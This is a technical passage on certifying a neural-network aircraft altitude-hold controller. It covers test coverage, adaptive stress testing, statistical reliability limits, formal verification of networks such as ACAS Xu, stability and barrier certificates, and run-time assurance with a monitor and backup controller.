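The "defects" in this experiment were deliberate attacks on image networks, which are quite different from faults in a flight controller. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they do not call coverage useless. Still, other studies of image networks also cast doubt on coverage as a guide to testing. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) rarely found a significant positive correlation between coverage and faults, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found coverage-driven testing less effective than methods that use the network's gradients.

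There is less evidence for controllers. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a study of two networks trained by reinforcement learning on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. High neuron coverage was not associated with high rewards. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes what seems to be the same study and reports a negative correlation between the two. But the reward measures how well the network drives, not how many faults a set of tests would find.

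A stopping rule also needs a score with a known maximum. Neural coverage, a measure from 2023, is based on how widely the outputs of each layer's units vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) use a simple example to show that adding tests can lower the score. If a unit's output is +10 in one test and −10 in another, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5, so the score falls.

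The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, it varied by up to 10.42%. The score also has no upper limit, so a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

Neuron coverage still has a modest use for the altitude hold. If a hidden unit never switches on in any test, its outgoing weights have never affected a tested command. The developer should find out which inputs switch it on, much as they would for a line of code that never ran. This check is quick because the network has only 128 units.

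### Covering the operating domain

Engineers can instead count the conditions they have tested. They can sort test flights into the same 30,000 combinations of height, speed, weight and other variables that they use to check the training data.

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives two reasons why this is difficult for reinforcement learning: the simulator generates the data during training, and there are no explicit functional requirements to test against. Neither has to stop the altitude hold's developer, who can choose the starting conditions of test flights separately from training and can test against the written requirements for the closed loop.

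One flight per box is a weak test because each box is large. A single height band covers 3,860 feet. Suppose the controller fails on 1% of the flights in a particular box. Ten random flights have about a 10% chance of finding the fault, and 300 have a 95% chance. Running 300 flights in every box would take nine million flights. At two minutes each, that is 300,000 simulated hours, which 100 machines, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, can finish in three hours.

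The same tests would take 34 years on one flight computer in real time. Engineers can choose a smaller set for the flight computer that still includes every combination of bands for any three parameters. The smaller set needs at least 500 flights, because ten heights, ten speeds and five weights already make 500 combinations. At two minutes each, 500 flights take about 17 hours.

Engineers should also check how much of the controller's output range the tests cover, because calm test flights could include every height and speed in the domain while hardly moving the elevator. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists measures that divide the possible actions into sections and count how many the tests reach.

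Counting boxes also does not account for the timing of disturbances. A vertical gust of 10 feet per second is mild, but six such gusts in time with the aeroplane's oscillation could do more harm than a single gust of 30.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for harmful sequences like this. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that makes a system fail in simulation. At each step, the adversary chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or another pilot's manoeuvres. Its total reward over T steps is

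log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T) + E

where p(x) is the probability density of disturbance x. E is a large bonus if the system fails. If it does not, E is −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing. The bonus directs the search towards failures, and the other terms favour likely disturbances over freak ones.

For the altitude hold, suppose the gusts in successive seconds are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 feet per second. The larger the sum of the squared gusts, the less likely the sequence. One gust of 30 feet per second and five seconds of calm give a sum of 900, while six gusts of 10 give 600, so the second sequence is about 400 times as likely. If both cause a failure, the search should return the second.

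Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

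The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, so these figures are not failure rates. Many also needed unusual flying, such as a pilot first manoeuvring against the instruction. But some three-aircraft failures came from the system itself. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

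Another version of the method exposes two systems to the same sequence of random disturbances and looks for cases where only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. A search for the reverse, where only TCAS failed, found 39. The developer of an altitude hold that copies an existing autopilot could use this version to find flights that the autopilot handles and the network does not.

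The original search explored a tree of possible disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning instead and found more probable failures, and found them more efficiently. Interest now extends to ships, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), and to adaptive spacecraft. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for such spacecraft, warns that simulation campaigns can produce more output than engineers can review. The altitude hold's tests therefore need automatic pass/fail checks.

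If a search finds nothing, either no failure exists or the search missed it. Ruling out the second possibility takes a proof.

### What failure-free hours show

Random testing allows a numerical claim. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn reaches about 3. After n failure-free hours, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

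λ < 3/n

Showing that the rate of catastrophic failures is below the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. For major failures, where the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, it takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years.

The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt. A network whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such networks in turn, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Any change to the weights also restarts the count, because the earlier hours were spent testing a different controller.

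Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. That probability implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Engineers could try to shorten the testing by fixing bugs as tests reveal them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

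Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that failures are independent enough for a critical system would take as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

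Butler and Finelli saw a choice between accepting a less demanding reliability target and no longer trying to measure reliability by experiment. Civil aviation takes the second option for software and relies on development assurance instead. Other industries give statistics a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

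### Faster simulation

Butler and Finelli considered running tests faster than real time, but saw little hope of doing so for flight control systems. These systems process ten or more inputs a second, and real-time systems typically use the full capacity of their computers.

That objection no longer applies to a controller as small as the altitude hold. In 3 billion hours, it would issue about 2 × 10¹⁴ commands, which take about 10¹⁸ multiplications. One modern graphics processor could do those multiplications in roughly a day. Simulating the aeroplane takes more computing, but 10,000 machines, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, would finish in 12.5 days.

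The result then depends on how accurately the simulator represents real flight. Suppose it omits ice on the tail, which is present for one flying hour in 10,000, and the controller fails in every such hour. The real failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, however many simulated hours pass without a failure. To support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the developer would have to show that dangerous gaps in the simulator affect less than one flying hour in a billion, which is as hard to measure as the failure rate itself.

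The estimated failure rate also depends on the assumed mix of flying conditions. Suppose the controller fails once per 1,000 hours of strong gusts and never otherwise. If strong gusts occupy 0.1% of flying time, the overall rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. On routes where they occupy 1%, it is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Simulation is therefore much more useful at level C than at level A. One fast machine can complete 300,000 simulated hours in 12.5 days, and the developer has to rule out dangerous gaps that affect one flying hour in 100,000. That is still demanding, but engineers can use flight recordings and weather records to examine conditions this common.

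### The 2026 certification proposal

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems in general, modelled on aviation. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then uses samples to calculate an upper limit on the actual failure probability, and the system passes if that limit is low enough. Setting the threshold in advance stops the developer from choosing one that the results happen to meet.

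The calculation uses two existing tools for networks that sort inputs into categories. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the network's highest score for a wrong category each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate the chance of a failure. gRoMA averages the estimates over many inputs and adds an error margin calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

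Levy and Perl apply this method to a car's emergency braking system with a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements and no sample size. If the threshold applies to each input, Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough sample size of ln(100)/(2m²) for 99% confidence and an error margin m. The margin cannot exceed 10⁻⁹, so the developer needs at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. A simple test with no failures would need only 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but for failures this rare it makes the method impractical.

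The bell curve also brings back the problem of extrapolation. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of 1,000 gives almost no information. If one altered input in a million makes the network fail in some unusual way, a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including one, so the fitted curve would probably miss it. Levy and Perl accept that an unsafe system with a narrow weakness could pass.

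On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 units, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. But an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The tools would also need substantial changes to work on the altitude hold, which outputs an elevator angle instead of choosing a category, and whose failures can develop over many commands.

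### A test plan for level C

A developer could combine the more useful methods in a plan like this one. The amounts are invented because DO-178C doesn't specify a number of test flights.

| Test | Amount | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests of every software requirement on the flight computer | Every line executed; MC/DC for the limiter |
| Hidden units | A check across all the simulated flights | Every unit on at least once, or an explanation |
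| Operating domain | 300 simulated flights in each possible box, up to 9 million in total | No broken closed-loop requirement |
| Disturbance sweeps | Stronger gusts, longer delays and larger changes in elevator effectiveness, in steps until control fails | First failure outside the domain |
| Failure search | 2,000 simulated flights from each of 1,000 starting conditions | No failure inside the domain |
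| Expected service | 3 million simulated hours in the expected mix of conditions | No major failure |
| Flight computer | At least 500 real-time flights, covering every combination of three parameters | Agreement with the simulated flights |
| Planted faults | 100 networks with known faults | All 100 rejected |

The service test's target is a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tenth of the limit for a major failure condition, because faulty sensors and actuators can also contribute to that condition. The test adds confidence in the network but does not replace the evidence that level C requires.

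The sweeps show how much margin the controller has beyond its domain. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) does this for small drones by raising the wind speed or payload step by step. One non-adaptive controller got much worse as the payload grew, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates.

A developer can check a test plan by running it on networks with deliberate faults. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a standard set of 10,000 images exposed only 44 of 101 deliberately altered image networks. For the altitude hold, the faulty networks might include one trained without examples of rearward centres of gravity and another that receives metres instead of feet. If either network passes the tests, the developer should improve the plan before relying on it.

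Before testing starts, a separate team should decide how much testing to do, what counts as a pass, and how many attempts to allow. If the network fails, the developer can add the failed flights to the training data, but the retrained network needs a complete set of new tests. With two attempts allowed, each needs about 3.7 million service hours instead of 3 million to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing a network at 5%. On 100 fast machines, that adds about seven hours to each attempt.

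## Proving properties of the network and the closed loop

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, including inputs that nobody simulated. For the altitude hold, the statement might be that the network commands at most 5 degrees of elevator for every input in its domain. A frozen network is a fixed formula, so a computer can prove or refute such a statement with algebra.

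### A two-unit network by hand

Take a network with one input and two hidden units. The input x is how far the aeroplane is below its selected height, in hundreds of feet, and the output u is a nose-up elevator command in degrees:

u = r(x) − r(x − 1)

As before, r replaces a negative number with zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 1.5 degrees when x is between −1 and 2.

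The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it includes a command of 2 degrees, which would require x to be 2 for the first unit and at most 1 for the second.

The engineer can then split the problem by whether each unit is on or off. Within each case, the formula is a straight line.

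| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

The largest command is 1 degree, which proves that the command stays within the limit. If the limit had been 0.8 degrees, the case with only the first unit on would have given a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

The altitude hold has far too many on/off patterns to check one by one, so the solver, the program that does the checking, has to avoid most of the splits. Sometimes one split determines whether several units are on or off. In the example, x is at most 0 when the first unit is off, so the second must be off too.

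A solver can also replace the kinked function r with straight lines. Over this range, r(x) is never above ⅔(x + 1), and r(x − 1) is never below ⅔(x − 1). Subtracting the second line from the first gives u ≤ 4/3, which proves the 1.5-degree limit without splitting. A solver using these lines would still have to split to prove a limit of 1.2 degrees.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The best-known use of these methods is on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table.

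The table was too big for aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes. A version about 180 times smaller still takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. To get answers faster, they later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden units. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

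Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. These could not rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, sought to prove properties of the networks. They extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. Their solver searches for an input that violates the property. It treats each hidden unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the unit's activation function. The solver repairs these violations one by one, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only after repairing it five times. It often had to split only about a tenth of the units into cases this way.

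The networks give each advisory a score, and the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
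| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved on all |
| The advisory is consistent within a given region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

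The solver settled 166 of the 171 questions, although the 41 proofs of the first property alone took about 110 hours. The refutation in the last row exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 refutations in the second row came from a fault in the property, which ruled out acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

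### How far solvers have come

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This places it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has many clauses, each with three yes-or-no variables written as 1 or 0, and at least one variable in each clause must be 1. The expression

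y = 1 − r(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if a clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. (If a clause needs a variable to be "no", the formula uses one minus its value.) A network that adds up y for n clauses can output n only if some choice of variables satisfies them all. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu benchmark, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The leading programs combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

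Levy and Perl argue that proofs are impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, and that they require access to weights that companies keep secret. The competition's results weaken the argument about size. The best program settled 160 of 200 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, although each question covered only slight changes to one picture. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A developer checking its own controller already has the weights. The altitude hold has 4,673 parameters, about a third as many as one ACAS Xu network, so solvers should be able to answer many questions about its commands.

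The original ACAS Xu questions are now settled, but they cover only a small part of what the networks do. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have not used formal verification to show that a network agrees with the whole table. They propose a "safety net", a small extra table that supplies the right advisory wherever the network is wrong.

### From commands to flight paths

All the ACAS Xu properties above are open-loop, meaning that they concern the network's output for a given input. A similar property for an altitude hold could be that the network never commands nose-down when the aeroplane is 300 feet too low and descending. A network that satisfies this property could still make the aeroplane oscillate. Katz and colleagues likewise deferred the question of whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid each other.

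Engineers can answer such questions with a closed-loop proof, which includes a model of the aircraft. One approach, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible states, such as all heights within 200 feet of the target and all vertical speeds up to 10 feet per second. The solver bounds the commands that the network could give in those states, uses the aircraft model to bound where the aircraft could be 50 milliseconds later, and repeats the process from the new set. If no set touches an unsafe state, the aircraft is safe for the period covered by those steps.

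The sets have to be slightly too large so that they miss nothing, and the excess can build up quickly. Suppose a height error x is between −1 and 1 foot, and the controller removes half of it at each step. The next error is x − 0.5x, which is between −0.5 and 0.5. But if the solver records only that x is within ±1 and the correction within ±0.5, its next bound must include corrections in the wrong direction, so it grows to ±1.5. After ten steps, the bound is ±58 feet, while the true error is within a thousandth of a foot.

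The shape of the sets causes a similar problem. When an aeroplane oscillates, its height and vertical speed trace a loop, so a square set of states rotates. At 3 radians per second, it turns 8.6 degrees in each 50-millisecond step. The smallest upright square that encloses the turned one is 14% wider. If each step encloses the previous square this way, the result after one second is 13 times too wide, even though the true set has not grown.

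Modern tools reduce both errors by using shapes that turn and shear with the motion and by tracking how each command depends on the state. They can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but dividing each of six dimensions into ten requires a million separate analyses. To check the altitude hold's settling time, each analysis would take 500 steps and would also have to allow for variation in weight, centre of gravity and airspeed.

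Researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance properties for simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X networks. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for this problem in which no tool was both scalable and complete (guaranteed to reach an answer eventually).

### Certificates of stability and safety

A certificate avoids this build-up because the solver only has to check one step at a time. For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state z. Here z measures how far the aeroplane is from steady flight at the selected height. The function must meet these conditions throughout a region around steady flight:

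- V = 0 at z = 0, and V > 0 everywhere else.
- V(z⁺) ≤ ρV(z) for some fixed ρ below 1, where z⁺ is the state one step later.

The region has to contain every state with V below some level, so that the aeroplane cannot leave it while V falls. After n steps, V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value, so the aeroplane settles at the selected height.

A certificate can also prove how quickly this happens. Suppose V is always at least the square of the height error in feet, and starts at 200², or 40,000. If V falls by at least 1% every 50 milliseconds, then after 25 seconds it is at most 40,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 263. The height error is therefore at most about 16 feet, which meets the 20-foot settling requirement.

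For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B < 0 in every unsafe state.
- dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, where B = 0, the last condition prevents B from decreasing, so the aeroplane cannot enter an unsafe state.

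Suppose the altitude hold must never descend below 400 feet. The height above 400 feet does not work as a barrier on its own, because an aeroplane at 401 feet might be sinking too fast to stop in time. The barrier has to include the sink rate v:

B = h − 400 − v²/(2a)

where h is the height and a is the strongest upward acceleration available, or 6.4 feet per second squared with the 0.2 g limiter. The last term is the height needed to stop the descent. At 20 feet per second it is 31 feet, so an aeroplane at 420 feet with that sink rate is already outside the safe set. At the edge, the controller meets the third condition only by pulling up with the full 0.2 g. (In a climb, v counts as zero.) Engineers can also use barrier functions in flight to correct unsafe commands.

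A controller can have more than one certificate. A failed search for one does not show that the controller is unsafe, because a certificate that the search missed might still exist.

### Training a controller with its certificate

The certificate can be a neural network, trained together with the controller. The training program produces both networks, and a solver looks for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and trains the networks again. This repeats until the solver proves that no such state exists or time runs out.

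The same solvers that check open-loop properties can do this work if the developer joins the controller, the certificate and the aircraft model into one large network. Ladner and colleagues include 12 such problems in the competition, each with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In a related benchmark, the developers approximated a small drone's motion with a ReLU network so that solvers could handle it. A proof about that network applies to the real drone only if the approximation error is small or the proof allows for it.

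The work grows quickly with the number of state variables. If a check needs 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Henzinger and colleagues point out that one flight visits only a tiny part of that space, so most of the checking is unnecessary. In their method, a monitor calculates at regular intervals during the flight where the vehicle could soon be, and verifies the certificate only there. If the check fails or takes too long, something else has to take control. They demonstrated the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The method makes large problems manageable, but an applicant cannot tell before the flight how often the monitor will find the certificate invalid.

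Another option is to restrict the network so that training can only produce stable controllers. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) does this for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that follows fast racing paths. A conventional controller keeps the drone stable, and a network adds corrections. The network receives the planned path and the difference between the drone's actual state and the state a model predicted. If the model is exact, that difference comes only from outside disturbances such as gusts, so the network's commands do not feed back into its input. The network is also structured so that its response to old inputs always dies away, whatever weights training produces.

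Pries and Ryll trained the network entirely in simulation and flew it on a real drone without further adjustment. Their stability proof starts from a conventional controller that is already stable, though they describe the guarantees as universal. If the model of the drone is wrong, the network's commands affect its own input and could destabilise the drone. The developer then has to use a bound on the model's error to limit how strongly the network can respond.

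### A search that puts no network on board

In October 2026, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, went further and removed the network from the flown controller. They used AI models to search for spacecraft controllers at design time. The AI proposes the numbers in a control law and its certificate, and an exact checker decides whether to accept them. For docking, the control law is

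u = Kz

where z holds two positions and two velocities, u is the thrust in two directions, and K is a table of eight numbers. Only this formula would fly. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the proof. For the best designs, Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, also verified the result.

The docking guarantee is that, from each of the mission's starting points, the spacecraft obeys a safety speed limit at every step and comes within the docking tolerance by a fixed deadline. The best AI models reached median deadlines of about 38 one-second steps, compared with 52 for the strongest standard method. A conventional optimiser that also chose its certificates to suit the task reached 40. In a harder problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, most searches did worse than a hand-tuned controller. The results therefore do not show that AI is needed to find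 such controllers.

The experiments give stronger evidence for checking proofs during the search. When selection kept certified designs, 515 of 10,120 new docking controllers had a valid certificate, compared with none when selection ranked controllers only by simulated cost. Jain and colleagues then looked for new certificates for 9,399 of those controllers and found only two. These were simple linear controllers, but the result suggests that developers who train first and look for a proof later may not find one.

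An explicit controller avoids much of the certification problem. Engineers can write its eight numbers into a requirement, trace them to code and test that code under DO-178C. The aircraft carries no trained network, so EASA's limits on machine-learning items probably would not apply. The proof does not depend on trusting the AI, as long as the checker is sound.

The proof still depends on the model of the vehicle. Jain and colleagues tested this on pursuit of a manoeuvring target. Their original model left out how far a thruster moves the spacecraft during each one-second step. When they added this effect, all 12 pursuit designs they rechecked kept a certificate, but the guaranteed capture distance grew by 2.9 to 4.7 times for the six best designs and by at most 1.55 times for the other six. The search had probably favoured designs that depended on the error in the model, much as reinforcement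 learning can exploit a faulty simulator.

The certification problem therefore becomes one of checking the aircraft model, where aviation has more experience. Engineers already build and check such models for conventional autopilots, and the models are usually accurate in the conditions where an altitude hold operates. This helps less when the aeroplane is damaged or close to a stall, because the model may then be poor. It does not help with tasks such as reading camera images, for which nobody has a suitable explicit formula.

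### What a proof can miss

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while a flight computer rounds them. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee a correct answer. Rounding can also determine whether a counterexample very close to a limit counts. If such a counterexample misses an output limit by no more than 0.0001, the competition organisers do not penalise the program that found it, but they do not use it to overrule another program's proof either.

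For a small controller, rounding is usually manageable. If rounding can change the elevator command by at most 0.01 degrees, the developer can guarantee a 5-degree limit by proving a limit of 4.99 degrees. Jain and colleagues found that single-precision rounding lowered the tolerable sensor error of their linear controllers by at most 0.4%. The code on the aircraft still has to match the network in the proof.

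Errors in the aircraft model are harder to cover. The developer can prove a property for a whole family of models, such as those with elevators between half and twice as effective as expected. A proof for a wider family applies to more real aircraft, but it is harder to find and its guarantee may be too weak to use. Jain and colleagues' docking certificates, for example, tolerate position errors of only about 0.5 to 1 millimetre, and they do not cover a constant sensor bias or what happens between one-second steps. As with domain randomisation, the result does not cover an effect that every model in the family leaves out.

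A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, so it cannot reveal a missing requirement, such as a limit on elevator reversals. The 35 harmless refutations on ACAS Xu show that people can write down the wrong property. In that case, the solver produced counterexamples that engineers could examine, but it produces none when it proves a badly chosen property.

### Credit under DO-333

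The FAA and EASA both recognise DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. It allows a developer to replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method never proves a property that is false, and the developer justifies every assumption. The developer must always run some tests on the flight computer, because a proof about code does not cover faults in how the code and the hardware work together.

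Where proofs replace tests, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with other checks. The developer has to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flow or unnecessary parts. Completeness includes specifying the required output for every input condition. The ACAS Xu table comes close to this, but the altitude hold's requirements don't specify individual elevator commands. A developer could use DO-333 for individual limits on the network's output, but would still lack the low-level requirements whose absence causes trouble at level C.

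The solver also has to be trustworthy. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the overall winner, which did so once. Under aviation rules, a developer who relies on a solver instead of checking its results has to qualify it as a tool. Qualification could be difficult for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

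Much of this difficulty goes away if the solver writes out each proof for a small, separate program to check, because the developer then needs to qualify only the checker. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually. Even a checker needs careful review. When Jain and colleagues audited their own process, they found that it would have accepted a forged proof of a false statement, and they fixed the flaw.

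In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on applying formal methods to learned systems, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven programs settled all 62 questions about them. The questions concern open-loop properties, such as whether a small change in sensor readings can change the estimate too much.

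A proof that the altitude hold keeps the aeroplane stable concerns the aircraft as well as the software. DO-333 covers only the software, so the applicant would have to present the closed-loop proof as part of the evidence for the whole system, together with flight data showing that the aircraft model is accurate enough.

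## Adding a monitor and a backup controller

If engineers cannot prove that a network will keep an aeroplane safe, they can still let it fly the aeroplane and add a simpler system that takes over before the aeroplane gets into serious danger. This is usually called run-time assurance. The engineers then need their strongest evidence for the simpler system, and that evidence is much easier to get.

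### The parts and their levels

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. They wanted to install new control software on a machine without shutting it down. The new version ran the machine while an older, trusted version stood by to take over if the machine came close to an unsafe state. Because only the trusted version had to be simple enough to verify, developers could make the new one as complicated as they liked.

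ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the approach into a standard practice for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The practice applies to any function that is too complex to assure in the usual way, whether or not it is learned. For an altitude hold whose faults could be catastrophic, the parts and their lowest permissible levels would be:

| Part | Job | Level |
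|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Calculates an elevator command every 50 milliseconds | C |
| Input manager | Checks the sensor readings and passes them to the monitor and the backup | A |
| Monitor | Works out whether the backup could still recover the aeroplane | A |
| Switch | Connects either the network or the backup to the elevator | A |
| Backup | Pulls up and holds a gentle climb | A |

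The last four need level A because if one of them fails at the same time as the network, nothing else prevents a crash. The monitor checks the aeroplane's height and motion, so it can catch a dangerous descent whatever the fault in the network. For the same reason, engineers can retrain the network without changing the monitor. The backup can be crude, since it only has to keep the aeroplane safe until the pilot takes over. A pilot can also serve as the backup, but takes longer to respond.

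### Setting the switching point

Suppose a network fault has the aeroplane descending at 20 metres per second, or about 3,900 feet per minute. After the monitor detects the problem, half a second passes before the backup has any effect, and the aeroplane loses 10 metres. The backup then pulls up with 0.5 g more than in level flight and stops the descent in another 41 metres. The total height needed is

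H = vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4.9) ≈ 51 metres

where v is the rate of descent, τ is the delay and a is the upward acceleration. The monitor must therefore act while the aeroplane is still more than 51 metres above the ground, with a margin for sensor error.

The formula assumes a steady descent during the delay, but a network that commands full nose-down keeps accelerating the aeroplane towards the ground until the switch acts. Each row in this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

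| Added assumption | Height needed |
|---|---|
| Steady descent at 20 m/s | 51 m |
| The network commands full nose-down during the delay | 74 m |
| The true rate of descent is 1 m/s more than measured | 80 m |
| The true height is 10 m less than measured | 90 m |
| The backup can add only 0.4 g | 107 m |

The last assumption is realistic for a slow aeroplane. If its wings stall at 110 knots in level flight, they stall at 135 knots in a 0.5 g pull-up, and the altitude hold's operating domain extends down to 130 knots.

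A monitor with these margins could have saved the aeroplane that hit the ground in the full-authority design, where the network commanded full nose-down at 400 feet. The monitor would act after about two seconds, at roughly 102 metres. If the sensors were accurate and the backup achieved 0.5 g, the aeroplane would level out about 30 metres above the ground.

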